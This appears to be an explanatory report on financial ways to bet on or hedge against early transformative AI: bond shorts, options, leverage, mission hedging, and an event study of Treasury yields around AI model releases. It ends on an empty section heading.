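# Betting on early transformative AI with bonds, options, leverage, private stakes and compute

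## What a bet on early transformative AI has to do

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy at least as much as the industrial revolution did, or that could end human control or human life. Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, an essay on forecasting, offers rough markers of the threshold, such as AI that has made half of all people permanently unemployable or doubled the global rate of technological progress. A person's timeline is a probability distribution over the date when such AI arrives. People may take a financial position that gains from early arrival because their timelines are shorter than market prices seem to imply, or because they expect to need money more if AI comes early. The familiar way is to buy shares in listed technology companies. The alternatives include betting against long-dated government bonds, buying options on a stock index, investing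 with borrowed money, buying into AI companies that are still private, acquiring claims on computing power and electricity, and making a wager with someone who disagrees.

By November 2026 some published timelines had become very short. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all thought that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Forecasters still disagreed, however. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of Lifland's co-authors, put the chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029 above 50%. Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind put it at around 20%, and his median date for full automation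 was 2040.

These forecasts concern different events. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists several that "timelines" can refer to, including the development of a system with given capabilities, its effects in the physical world, and the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome. Bond and share prices may move when any of these happens, or when investors come to expect it.

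### Mispricing and hedging

Suppose transformative AI either arrives early, with probability p, or does not. A contract pays k dollars for each dollar staked if it arrives early, and nothing otherwise. Ignoring interest, the expected payoff per dollar is p × k, so the bettor breaks even on average when p = 1/k. If k is 10, the break-even probability is 10%.

The examples in this report use a stake of $100,000. If a winning bet pays $1,000,000 and the bettor thinks the true probability of winning is 25%, the expected payout is $250,000, for an average gain of $150,000. Even by that estimate, the bettor has a 75% chance of losing the whole stake. This is a bet on mispricing, so it has merit only if 25% is a better estimate than the 10% implied by the price. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue that the prospect of transformative AI should raise real interest rates, so low long-term rates mean either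 that transformative AI is probably decades away or that markets are badly wrong.

Hedging requires no quarrel with the market. Someone who expects to lose a salary when AI arrives has reason to want money in that future, much as a homeowner wants money after a fire, and homeowners buy insurance knowing that on average they will get back less than they pay. Let an extra dollar be worth m times as much to the hedger if AI arrives early as it is otherwise. Keeping the dollar is then worth p × m + (1 − p), and staking it is worth p × k × m. The two are equal when

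p = 1 / (1 + m(k − 1)).

With m = 1, the break-even probability is 1/k, as before. With k = 10 and m = 3, it drops to 1/28, or about 3.6%. So a hedger who gives early arrival only a 5% chance can sensibly buy a contract that returns, on average, fifty cents per dollar staked. This holds for the first dollars staked. As the potential winnings grow, each further dollar in the early-arrival future is worth less and m falls, so the argument supports a moderate stake more readily than a large one.

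An m of 3 is close to what *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) implies. The paper, which AI agents mostly wrote to Chen's specification, models a sudden jump in AI that raises total consumption by half but halves the typical household's share, so the household consumes 25% less. With the model's risk aversion coefficient of 4, an extra dollar is then worth (1/0.75)⁴, or about 3.2 times as much. The 25% fall is an assumption, and a 10% fall would give an m of only about 1.5. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) gives another reason for a high m. In its model, the wealth a household holds when transformative AI arrives determines how much automated labour it controls afterwards, so money held on that date buys a lasting share of the new economy.

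If many investors hedge against early transformative AI, they bid up the price of assets that pay off if it arrives, so those prices overstate how likely investors think it is. Investors who put early arrival at 3% but value money three times as much in that case would pay about 8.5 cents for a contract that pays a dollar if it happens. An outsider might conclude that they put the chance at 8.5%. In Chen's model, a yearly chance of 1% is enough to make AI shares trade at 26.5 times their dividends, compared with 13.3 times for other shares. A bettor who correctly thinks that investors underrate AI may therefore still pay full price for the assets that would gain from it.

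Charities have their own version of the hedging argument. Roth Tran (2017), in *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?*, named it mission hedging. A foundation that fights lung cancer might hold more tobacco shares than an ordinary investor would, because tobacco shares do well when people smoke more, and that is when the foundation has most use for money. In Roth Tran's model, the benefit of moving a dollar from asset B to asset A is proportional to

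Cov(U, r_A − r_B) + E[U] × E[r_A − r_B],

where U is the value of an extra dollar to the foundation and r is an asset's return. The product on the right is the ordinary comparison of average returns. The covariance is positive if A tends to beat B when money is most valuable, and it can outweigh a lower average return.

*A generalized strategy of mission hedging*, a forum post that extends the idea to other causes, gives a numerical example. A climate charity with $1 million can hold a diversified portfolio that earns $50,000 whatever happens, or fossil-fuel shares that earn $10,000 if warming is mild and $60,000 if it is severe, with equal odds. The shares earn $35,000 on average, $15,000 less than the portfolio. But if $1,000 buys 10 years of healthy life under mild warming and 100 under severe warming, the charity buys an average of 3,050 years with the shares and 2,750 with the portfolio.

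Extending this argument to AI is shaky. It requires that donations do more good when AI comes early, but according to the same post, a problem may become so bad that money no longer helps. *Philanthropists Probably Shouldn’t Mission-Hedge AI Progress* applied a similar model to AI safety and found that a hedge usually did less good than a diversified portfolio with some borrowing. Its author admits more or less making up the assumed relation between AI progress and the value of money, so the result is little more than a caution.

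People often have both reasons. *My simple AGI investment & insurance strategy*, a post by an investor who buys long-dated options on broad share indexes, argues that options dealers underestimate how far an index could rise, and adds that the options will compensate the author when AI makes the author's skills worthless. The two reasons are still worth separating, because evidence that markets price AI correctly would defeat the argument from mispricing but not the argument for insurance.

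### Why some people look past listed shares

Much of the value in AI has been in private companies, and Chen builds the model around this. In the model, founders and early investors hold equity that the public cannot buy, so the public buys listed AI shares as a partial substitute.

Listed shares also carry risks unrelated to timelines, such as recessions, lawsuits and competitors. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* observes that stakes in the leading AI companies are worth most if timelines are short, since a longer wait leaves more time for a crash or for rivals to overtake the leaders. The statistical link between shares and AI progress has been weak, at least in older data. *Philanthropists Probably Shouldn’t Mission-Hedge AI Progress* found a correlation of 0.17 between an index of semiconductor shares and scores on machine-learning tests from 2008 to 2021,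 against 0.15 for the S&P 500. Those data end before the release of ChatGPT, and the link may well be stronger now.

The size of the payoff also matters. A share that triples turns $100,000 into $300,000, a gain of $200,000. A contract with k = 20 delivers the same gain from a stake of about $10,500. If AI is late, the share does better, because it will probably keep most of its value while the contract will be worth nothing. But a person with strong views and modest savings may find a tripling too small.

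### How the instruments work

A bond is a promise of fixed payments, so a buyer who pays less for it earns a higher return, or yield. A bond that makes a single payment of $1,000 in ten years costs $676 at a yield of 4% a year. If yields rise to 5%, its price falls to $614, a loss of 9%. A bond's duration is roughly the percentage by which its price falls when its yield rises by one percentage point. Longer bonds have higher duration, and the same rise in yields would cut the price of a thirty-year version of this bond by about 25%. The quoted yield is a nominal rate. Subtracting expected inflation gives the real interest rate, so a 5% yield with 3% expected inflation is a real rate of about 2%.

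A short position makes money when an asset's price falls. The short seller borrows the asset, sells it, and later buys it back to return to the lender. Selling $100,000 of the ten-year bond short at a yield of 4% would earn about $9,100 before interest and fees if the yield rose to 5%. If the price rises, the short seller loses money, and the loss on a shorted share has no upper limit.

A call option is the right, but not the obligation, to buy an asset at a fixed price, called the strike, until a set date. Suppose a share index stands at 100, and a two-year call with a strike of 140 costs 1. Traders describe this call as far out of the money because its strike is well above the current price. If the index is at 160 when the call expires, the call is worth 20, and $100,000 of such calls becomes $2 million. If the index is at 135, the call expires worthless even though the index has risen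 35%. The price of a call depends heavily on how much traders expect the index to fluctuate. Implied volatility is the size of future fluctuations implied by the call's price under a standard formula.

Leverage is market exposure divided by the investor's own capital. An investor with $100,000 who borrows $200,000 and buys $300,000 of shares has leverage of 3. If the shares fall by 20%, they are worth $240,000 and the debt is still $200,000, so the investor has $40,000 of capital left and leverage of 6. At about this point the lender is likely to make a margin call, which means it demands more collateral and can sell the shares if the investor doesn't provide it. If the shares fall by a third from their purchase price, they are worth only as much as the debt, and the investor has no capital left.

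Two further terms apply to every instrument. Liquidity is how easy it is to sell something quickly at close to the going price, and stakes in private companies tend to have little of it. Counterparty risk is the risk that whoever owes a payment fails to make it.

### Four scenarios

"AI arrives early" covers futures in which the same position would do very differently, so the two-state example needs refining. Four scenarios will serve:

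1. *Fast transition.* Transformative AI arrives within about five years, growth jumps, and markets and contracts keep working.
2. *Crash first.* Transformative AI arrives within about five years, but AI-related prices fall by half on the way.
3. *Breakdown.* AI arrives early and brings catastrophe, the seizure of assets or the failure of markets.
4. *Slow progress.* No transformative AI appears for decades.

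Leveraged investors have to fear the crash-first case because they can lose most or all of their capital even if their timeline is right. The investor above, with $300,000 of shares and $200,000 of debt, would see the shares fall to $150,000 and end up owing $50,000 more than they were worth, or would have lost most of the capital earlier in a forced sale. Someone who had put $100,000 into the same shares without borrowing would still have $50,000 of them when the recovery began.

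The possibility of breakdown, in which nobody pays, lowers the chance that a bet on early arrival pays off. Suppose a bettor gives early arrival a probability of 30% but thinks that a third of that would be breakdown. The chance of being paid is then only 20%. A contract with k = 4 breaks even at 25%, so it looks attractive at 30% but is a bad buy at 20%.

None of the scenarios covers arrival in twelve years. To the owner of a two-year option, that is slow progress, while the owner of a stake in a private company may be content to wait.

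### Four questions for every instrument

A bet on early transformative AI needs an asset whose price would move if AI arrived early. Several things have to happen for AI to affect that price, and any of them can fail to. For example, AI may transform the economy while the profits go to companies outside the index the bettor owns. The price can also move before AI arrives. *My simple AGI investment & insurance strategy* points out that options expiring in two or three years could pay off even if large-scale automation came only in 2030, provided that traders saw it coming and raised prices before the options expired.

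*Does it pay before money loses its use?* In the hedger's formula, m can fall as well as rise. If money is worthless after AI arrives, m is zero, the break-even probability is 100%, and no odds are good enough. Even an enforceable contract is useless if the proceeds can't buy anything that matters. So the bettor needs to be paid, or at least be able to sell at a higher price, while there is still something to spend the money on.

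*What does waiting cost?* The investor who borrowed $200,000 at 6% pays $12,000 a year in interest, or 12% of the original capital. The buyer of short-lived contracts has to keep replacing them. Suppose a bettor sees a 40% chance that transformative AI arrives in the next ten years, spread evenly, and buys a one-year contract with k = 10 each January. Each contract breaks even if the chance of arrival that year is 10%. The chance is 4% in the first year and, if transformative AI has not yet arrived, a little over 6% in the tenth, so each purchase loses money on average. A single ten-year contract with the same k would be well worth buying, because it also breaks even at 10% and the bettor sees a 40% chance of arrival.

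Whoever owes the payment must be able to make it in the scenario where the bet wins. This may be a clearing house that stands behind an exchange, a broker, the manager of a private fund, or an acquaintance who bet against early transformative AI. In that scenario, they may have just lost their own income.

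## Shorting long-dated government bonds

In January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that anyone who expects transformative AI soon should bet on a rise in long-term real interest rates, most simply by shorting long-dated government bonds. They mention one person who had made this trade, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who had written publicly about being short 30-year bonds. The post became an academic paper in November 2023, and they were still revising it in June 2026.

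Interest rates are appealing to bet on because Chow and colleagues claim that the prospect of either explosive growth or extinction from AI would push real rates up. Share prices are harder to interpret because they combine hopes for AI companies' profits with fears that AI will kill everyone, which would make the shares worthless.

### Why growth and extinction both raise the real rate

Suppose someone can either spend one more unit today or lend it for a year at a real rate r. Spending it is worth u′(C₀), the value of a little extra consumption at today's level. Lending it brings back 1 + r units next year, each worth u′(C₁). The lender marks these down by a factor β for impatience, and gets to enjoy them only with probability s, the chance of being alive. If lending were the better choice, people would lend more and the rate would fall. If spending were better, they would lend less and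 it would rise. The rate therefore settles where

u′(C₀) = β × s × (1 + r) × u′(C₁).

Economists call this the Euler equation. To get numbers from it, assume that u′(C) = C^(−γ), where γ measures how much people dislike uneven consumption. With γ = 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who consumes twice as much, and with γ = 2 it is worth a quarter as much. If consumption grows at a rate g, taking logarithms of both sides gives, approximately,

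r = ρ + h + γg,

where ρ is the annual rate of impatience and h is the annual probability of extinction.

With ρ = 1% and γ = 1, the values in the forum post, the real rate is 3% if growth is 2% a year and there is no risk of extinction. If growth jumps to 30% a year, the post's benchmark for AI-driven growth, the real rate is 31%. People who expect to be much richer next year have little reason to save and would rather borrow, so lenders can demand a high rate. Economists disagree widely about γ. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) gives a usual range equivalent to a γ between 0.5 and 5. Even at 0.5, the rate would be 16% with 30% growth.

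If growth stays at 2% but there is also a 10% annual chance of extinction, the real rate rises from 3% to about 13%, because saving is pointless if nobody will be around to spend the money. In the forum post's more extreme example, someone who sees a 50% chance of extinction next year and borrows $10 at a zero rate expects to repay only $5. Borrowing stays attractive until the rate reaches 100%. Real rates in the authors' historical data never went above 5%.

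The formula treats growth as known in advance. When growth is uncertain, people save more as a precaution, and the real rate falls by ½γ² times the variance of growth. With γ = 2, a standard deviation of 10 percentage points lowers the real rate by 2 percentage points. AI that might make people either much richer or much poorer could therefore lower rates.

The academic paper also describes two cases in which growth would not change the rate. People might care only about how their consumption compares with everyone else's, or new products might keep extra spending valuable however rich people became. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) also objects that "economic growth" is not really one thing. Extinction risk would still raise the rate in both of the paper's cases. The effect could also be stronger than the basic formula implies. In Maresca's model,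 where households compete for wealth before AI arrives, one-year rates rise to between 10 and 16%.

### From an arrival date to a 30-year yield

A 30-year yield is roughly the average of the one-year rates that investors expect over the next 30 years. If everyone knew that explosive growth would start in exactly 20 years, the one-year real rate would be 3% for the first 20 years and 31% for the last ten, so today's 30-year real yield would be about 12%.

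A 50% chance that transformative AI arrives in year 20 raises the yield by much less than half as much as certainty would. A bond that pays one inflation-adjusted dollar in 30 years is worth about 41 cents now if AI never arrives, and less than 4 cents if it arrives in year 20. The average is about 22 cents, which corresponds to a yield of 5.1%, only about two percentage points higher than if AI never arrives. Nearly all of the bond's price comes from the future without AI, because an extra dollar is worth so little in the richer future with it.

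As a rule of thumb, if transformative AI has probability q of arriving before a bond pays out, that prospect can lower the bond's price by at most a fraction q. It can therefore raise a 30-year yield by at most −ln(1 − q)/30, or 2.3 percentage points for q = 50%. If transformative AI does arrive and growth reaches 30%, the price falls most of the way to zero.

Chow and colleagues ran a fuller version of this calculation using a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which gives transformative AI a 2% chance of arriving each year until 2030, 3% a year through 2036 and 4% a year through 2052. Compounded, this gives a 63% chance within 30 years. They assumed that AI would cause extinction in 15% of cases and economic growth of 30% a year in the rest. Their model produced a 30-year real interest rate of 5.9%, against 2.8% with no prospect of transformative AI. The actual rate was 1.6%, so the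 model's estimate was too high even without AI, and they put more weight on the difference of about three percentage points between the two estimates than on the level of either.

The odds of extinction hardly mattered. Moving them from 0 to 100% raised the model's rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%. Timelines mattered a great deal:

| Assumed chance of transformative AI | Rise in the 30-year real rate (percentage points) |
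|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 |
| 45% by 2043 (Cotra's forecast) | 3 |
| 50% by 2032, same yearly chance afterwards | 6.5 |
| 50% by 2027, same yearly chance afterwards | 13 |

The last two rows depend heavily on the chance of arrival assumed after the first five or ten years. If the yearly chance stays constant, even odds of arrival within five years leave only a 1 in 64 chance that AI has not arrived after 30. But many people with short timelines expect AI to take a long time if it does not come soon. Someone who gave even odds of arrival within five years and no chance afterwards should expect a rise of at most 2.3 points, even if every investor came to agree.

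### Growth and real rates in the data

Testing the theory requires a measure of real rates. Most bonds make fixed nominal payments, so researchers usually have to guess what inflation investors expected. Chow and colleagues instead used inflation-linked bonds. Payments on these bonds rise with consumer prices, so their yields are already real rates. For the forum post, they plotted these yields against economic growth over the following 10, 15 and 20 years in the United States and Britain, and over the following 10 years in Australia and Canada. Higher real rates tended to precede faster growth. But the oldest series begins in 1985, the periods overlap and the four economies move together, so the charts contain far fewer independent observations than plotted points.

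The academic paper has better evidence. It compares ten-year real rates with ten-year growth forecasts from a survey of professional forecasters covering up to 89 countries. Among inflation-linked bonds, one extra percentage point of expected GDP growth went with a real rate about 0.6 percentage points higher. In comparisons of changes over time instead of levels, most estimates lay between 0.3 and 0.9, with an average of 0.53 across all specifications. Every estimate was positive. But expected growth explained at most about a quarter of the variation in real rates, and no more than a tenth of the variation in their changes.

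Taken literally, the average estimate means that a 28-point jump in expected growth would raise real rates by about 15 points instead of 28. That would still be enormous, but it extrapolates far beyond the data, which come from small revisions to ordinary growth forecasts. To limit the influence of outliers, the estimates exclude observations in which expected growth moved by more than half a point between surveys. Including them leaves the signs of the coefficients unchanged, and most stay significant.

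There is almost no direct evidence on how people respond to extinction risk, so the paper relies on studies of individuals. When a new AIDS therapy raised life expectancy in Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These studies support the idea that people invest less when they expect to die sooner, but they can't show that bond investors would react to a risk that threatens everyone at once.

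The June 2026 version keeps the main claims. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) summarise it as arguing that either rapid growth or existential risk would raise long-term real rates. Andrews and Farboodi (2026) report in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* that it again finds a positive link between growth and medium-term real rates, whereas earlier studies, which often used shorter-term rates or other measures of inflation, found a modest or negative one. The time horizon may explain part of the disagreement, because a central bank that raises rates slows the economy for a year or two, which can hide or reverse a relationship that holds over decades.

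### The trillion-dollar estimate

The forum post estimates that "easily $1 trillion" was at stake in the US Treasury market alone. Private investors held about $17 trillion of Treasuries, with an average duration of about four years, so a three-percentage-point rise in yields would cut their value by about 12%, or $2.04 trillion. Bonds with more than ten years to maturity accounted for 55% of this sensitivity to yields. If only their yields rose, the loss would be about $1.1 trillion, which the post rounds down to $1 trillion.

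This is the amount that all private holders together would lose. It shows that the mispricing would be large if it existed, but it is little help in estimating what one bettor could earn, which depends on how the bettor takes the position and how long the rise takes.

### Ways to take the position

A bettor first has to choose between nominal and inflation-linked bonds. The theory concerns only the real part of a nominal yield. If AI raises the real rate by three points but lowers expected inflation by two by making goods cheaper to produce, nominal yields rise by only one point, and someone who shorted nominal bonds gains from only a third of the rise in the real rate. The same short could also profit from a burst of inflation unrelated to AI. Shorting inflation-linked bonds isolates the real rate, but the short seller has to pay the bonds' inflation compensation.

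The post suggests shorting LTPZ, an exchange-traded fund of long-dated inflation-linked Treasuries with a duration of about 20. For a $100,000 short sale, a US broker will typically hold the proceeds as collateral and ask for another $50,000, and will demand more if the fund's price rises. While the position is open, the short seller pays a fee to borrow the shares and reimburses the lender for every distribution the fund pays. Large investors earn interest on the sale proceeds, but small ones often get little or none.

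A seller of Treasury bond futures agrees to deliver a bond at a set price on a set date. The exchange's clearing house requires a deposit of a few per cent of the contract's value and settles gains and losses in cash every day. If long bonds yield 5% and short-term borrowing costs 4%, the seller loses about $1,000 a year per $100,000 of bonds as long as yields don't change. If short-term rates are above long-term ones, the seller makes a gain instead. The main contracts are based on nominal bonds and expire every three months, so anyone betting over a longer period has to keep replacing them.

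In an interest-rate swap, the bettor pays a fixed rate on a notional sum for, say, 30 years and receives a floating short-term rate. The cost of holding the position is the gap between the two rates. Both sides post collateral as the contract's value changes. Dealers mostly reserve these swaps for institutions. Adding an inflation swap, in which the bettor pays actual inflation and receives a fixed rate, turns the position into a bet on real rates.

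A put on a bond fund is the right to sell shares of the fund at a fixed price, so it gains value when the fund's price falls. Suppose a fund trades at 100 and holds 25-year bonds with 5% coupons, and a two-year put with a strike of 80 costs 2. If yields rise from 5% to 8%, the fund falls to about 68 and the put pays 12, six times its cost. If yields rise only to 6%, the fund falls to about 87 and the put expires worthless. The buyer posts no collateral and can lose no more than the price of the put, but has to buy another each time one expires to keep the position.

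*Inverse funds* do the shorting on the investor's behalf. The post lists three that bet against nominal Treasuries with more than 20 years to run. TBF aims for the opposite of the bonds' daily return, TBT for twice the opposite, and TTT for three times. They need no margin account, and the investor can't lose more than the stake. They charge around 1% a year, and resetting the leverage every day loses money when prices go back and forth. If bonds rise 10% one day and fall back to where they started the next, a triple inverse fund loses 30% and then gains about 27%, leaving it down 11%.

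*Borrowing long at a fixed rate* is also a bet against bonds, since the borrower has in effect issued one. Someone who takes out a 30-year mortgage at 6% and keeps $100,000 of the money in Treasury bills at 4% loses $2,000 a year. If short-term rates later rise to 12%, the same position earns $6,000 a year. The house is the collateral, and the lender normally can't demand more just because interest rates have moved. In the United States the borrower can usually refinance if rates fall, which a short seller can't do. Unexpected inflation also helps the borrower, because the debt is nominal. The drawbacks are that income and property limit the amount someone can borrow, and that the monthly payments continue even if the borrower loses their job to AI.

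Chow and colleagues recommend borrowing for another reason. A short seller profits only if bond prices fall before a catastrophe, whereas a philanthropist who borrows can spend the money on AI safety right away. This strategy, which they call impatient philanthropy, works even if AI kills everyone overnight and bond prices never move.

### A worked example

Suppose a bettor shorts $100,000 of a zero-coupon bond that makes a single payment of $432,000 in 30 years, which is a yield of 5%. If the yield jumps to 6% the next day, the bond is worth about $75,200 and the bettor has made $24,800. If it jumps to 8%, the bond is worth $43,000 and the gain is $57,000. An estimate based on duration alone would put the gain from the three-point rise at about $86,000. Such estimates are too high for large rises because each further rise in the yield takes a percentage off a lower price. For the same reason,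 the post's estimate that LTPZ would lose 60% if real rates rose three points is too high, and a loss nearer 45% is more realistic.

Waiting reduces these gains, because the bond's price rises towards its final payment. The table assumes that the bettor earns 3.5% a year after fees on the sale proceeds, and that the yield stays at 5% until the end of the wait, then moves all at once.

| Final yield | Moves at once | Moves after 5 years | Moves after 10 years |
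|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (no change) | $0 | −$8,900 | −$21,800 |
| 6% | +$24,800 | +$18,100 | +$6,300 |
| 8% | +$57,000 | +$55,700 | +$48,300 |

Ten years of carrying costs use up most of the gain from a one-point rise in yields, but a three-point rise is still worth waiting for. A small investor whose broker pays no interest on the short-sale proceeds does much worse. After five years, that investor loses about $700 on a one-point rise and gains only $36,900 on a three-point rise.

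A short seller can also lose the deposit before yields rise. If the yield falls from 5% to 4%, the bond's price rises from $100,000 to $133,300, and the loss is two-thirds of a $50,000 deposit. At 3%, the loss is $78,100, more than the whole deposit. Yields often fall this way in a recession or a stock-market crash, when investors seek safety and central banks cut rates. In the crash-first scenario, the short seller may therefore face a margin call shortly before the rise in yields they bet on.

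Chow and colleagues calculated that a three-point rise in yields would earn 162% on TTT, the triple inverse fund (three points, times a duration of 18, times three). A commenter on the forum post pointed out that 162% over ten years is only about 10% a year, roughly what shares had earned. The commenter also assumed an 80% loss if AI did not arrive, because TTT had lost about 85% of its value over the previous decade. With even odds of AI within ten years, the commenter estimated a return of about 5 to 6% a year.

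That figure is too high, because the commenter subtracted the full loss from the full win without halving either. A $10,000 stake would become either $26,200 or $2,000, an average of $14,100 after ten years, or 3.5% a year. Another reader replied that duration measures a bond's sensitivity to yields, not a waiting time, so the fund could earn its 162% within a single year if yields rose that quickly. That is true, but the bettor then has to be right about when investors will change their minds as well as about AI. The 162% is also approximate, since daily resetting raises the fund's return when yields climb steadily and reduces it when they zigzag.

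### Treasury yields since the proposal

Yields have risen since then. The 30-year nominal Treasury yield was about 3.7% in January 2023. On August 21, 2026, it was 5.27%, according to the official series, FRED's *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 30-Year Constant Maturity* (2026). In late September it passed 5.61%, its highest since 2002, according to The Straits Times' *US 30-year treasury yield rises to highest level since 2002* (2026). Morningstar's *30-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 5.234%* (2026), which uses market prices, reports that the yield peaked at 5.664% on October 5 and fell to 5.234% by November 25.

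The real yield was 1.6% at the end of 2022. In the Mercatus Center podcast *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), recorded on March 31, Halperin put it at 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years but still within historical norms.

Someone who shorted $100,000 of a 30-year zero-coupon bond at 3.7% in January 2023 would have been about $30,000 ahead at the October peak and $22,000 ahead on November 25, before interest and fees. Investing the sale proceeds at 4% a year after fees would have added about $16,000. Holding the short position was unusually cheap in this period because short-term rates were above long-term ones for much of 2023 and 2024. With inflation of about 3% a year and the real yield rising to 2.75%, shorting an inflation-linked bond would have earned less, roughly $14,000 by March 2026 before interest and fees.

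Most of this gain probably had little to do with transformative AI. Halperin attributes the rise in real rates since the pandemic mainly to monetary policy and the fight against inflation. The Straits Times blamed the September sell-off on inflation worries and heavy corporate borrowing, and large federal deficits have added to the supply of Treasuries. Christensen and Rudebusch, however, cite Federal Reserve governor Stephen Miran's argument that recent fiscal policy, including higher tariffs, was holding down the natural rate of interest. Andrews and Farboodi found that yields tended to fall rather than rise around the release of major AI models.

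AI has probably contributed to higher interest rates in a more ordinary way. Halperin thinks that borrowing to build data centres is probably pushing rates up already, and mentions a bond of about $27 billion issued by Meta. In *How is AI influencing interest rates?*, an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, Horwich (2026) agrees that data-centre investment pushes rates up, but finds that weaker housing investment has offset this for now. AI-related price increases and spending by people whose wealth has grown add to the upward pressure.

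Companies that borrow to build data centres also raise interest rates, even if the data centres turn out to be a bad investment. This differs from the mechanism in the proposal, where rates rise because people expect to be rich or dead and so save less. If AI-related share prices collapsed, these companies would stop much of their borrowing, and a short seller who had profited from it could lose the gains just as quickly.

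## Whether AI progress raises or lowers bond yields

The case for shorting bonds assumes that investors will demand higher yields as they come to expect more from AI. Andrews and Farboodi tested a similar claim by tracking US government bonds around the release of new AI models. They found that yields fell, mostly around releases after which forecasters expected advanced AI sooner. Someone who had shorted bonds because they expected advanced AI soon would have lost money around those releases, even though the releases supported their forecast.

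### Thirty release dates

The July 2026 version of the study covers major updates to the flagship models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 to GPT-5.2 in December 2025. These labs most consistently ranked near the top of Arena, a leaderboard on which users compare models' answers. For each of the 30 release dates, Andrews and Farboodi measured yields on nominal and inflation-linked Treasuries from 30 trading days before the release to 30 after.

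Yields fell by an average of more than ten basis points (0.1 percentage points) at some maturities around AI model releases, and were still down about six weeks after release. The fall began 10 to 15 trading days before release. News may have leaked by then, since labs had given outsiders early access to some of the models.

By 2025, releases came so close together that one day could fall within several of these windows. Andrews and Farboodi therefore ran a regression that divides each day's change in yields among all the releases whose windows include that day. The method assumes that the effects of different releases add up and follow the same course over time.

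With only thirty dates, and yields moving for many reasons, chance alone could produce such a result. To estimate how often it would, the permutation test repeated the regression on 5,000 sets of random dates, each with the same number of dates per calendar year as the real releases. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the real one if releases have no effect.

This test treats release dates as independent, but a lab may rush out a model because a rival has just released one. The time-shift test preserves the gaps between releases by keeping the dates fixed and shifting the whole series of yields by up to 199 trading days in either direction. However, it needs 199 days of data after the last release, so it can use only 22 of the 30 dates.

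Some releases disappoint, so Andrews and Farboodi separated good news from bad using forecasts from Metaculus, a website where members of the public forecast future events. They used forecasts of when the first general AI system will appear, meaning a single system that can pass a demanding Turing test, control robots and do well on tests of knowledge. They counted a release as good news about the pace of progress if the median forecast moved to an earlier date during the 15 trading days on either side of it. Seventeen releases were good news and 13 were bad. The table gives p-values, corrected for the number of bonds tested.

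| Releases | Permutation, 15 days either side | Permutation, 30 days | Time shift, 15 days | Time shift, 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 0.039 | 0.132 | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| 17 good-news releases | 0.007 | 0.040 | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| 13 bad-news releases | 0.976 | 0.744 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

In the shorter window, chance does not explain the fall in yields around good-news releases well. Yields also tended to fall further when the forecast moved further forward, with a rank correlation of 0.59 for 20-year Treasuries. Over the longer window, that correlation is only 0.17, which is indistinguishable from zero.

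Bad news did not raise yields, although it should have if good news lowers them. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that the bad news was not really bad. On another Metaculus question, whether human-level AI will exist before 2040, the forecast probability rose by an average of 0.5 percentage points around the supposedly bad releases and 1.3 points around the good ones. Nearly all of that movement came in 2022 and 2023, after which the forecast was too close to 100% to rise much further.

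The collapse of Silicon Valley Bank, four days before the release of GPT-4 and Claude 1, could also explain one of the falls in yields. Leaving out that date, or any other single date, makes little difference to the results. Leaving out certain groups of two or three dates removes the statistical significance, though yields still fall around good-news releases. The pattern also remains after controlling for economic surprises, stock-market volatility and the tone of the news, at least for longer bonds. However, neither the S&P 500 nor Nvidia's shares moved consistently around the same dates, which is strange because Nvidia's share price is one of the first places where a change in investors' views on AI should appear.

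The result has held up as the sample has grown. The 2025 version of the study covered 17 releases, all from 2023 and 2024, including some by the Chinese lab DeepSeek. The 2026 version drops DeepSeek from the main sample, and more than half of its release dates are in 2025. Estimates for the good-news releases have the same sign in 2022–23, 2024 and 2025, although each period has too few releases to prove much.

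### From yields to beliefs

The formula used to argue for shorting bonds, r = ρ + h + γg, can also translate a fall in yields into a change in beliefs. Andrews and Farboodi applied a version of it to the real rates that bond prices imply for lending that starts ten years from now. Around releases, these rates fell by about 0.098 percentage points relative to other dates. If γ is 2, that could reflect either a 0.049-point fall in expected annual growth, with h unchanged, or a 0.098-point fall in h, the annual probability of an extreme outcome, with expected growth unchanged.

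An extreme outcome here is one after which money stops mattering. *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025), the first version of the study, called the two possibilities "doom" (extinction) and "bliss" (growth so fast that it ends material scarcity). An extra dollar is worthless in both cases, so bond prices cannot show which one investors have in mind. Greater uncertainty about growth could also lower rates, but it should lower them more at longer horizons, and Andrews and Farboodi found no sign of that.

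Over 30 releases, the fall in expected growth adds up to 1.47 points, enough to reduce long-run growth from 2% a year to about 0.5%. The fall in the chance of doom or bliss adds up to 2.93 points, so investors would have had to put that chance at nearly 3% a year when ChatGPT came out and close to zero three years later. Neither is believable, and real yields rose over roughly the same period, so other forces would have had to outweigh the effect of the releases. Perhaps part of each fall reversed after the six weeks, or the formula leaves out something important. Andrews and Farboodi consider the formula's assumptions implausible and treat the figures as a reason to look for other explanations.

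Changes in the odds of doom or bliss cannot fully explain how bonds moved around the releases. Either outcome would make nominal and inflation-linked bonds equally worthless, so a change in its probability should not affect their relative price. But long-dated nominal bonds gained on inflation-linked ones, which suggests that investors came to expect lower inflation. Someone short nominal bonds would have lost on both counts.

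### Open and closed models

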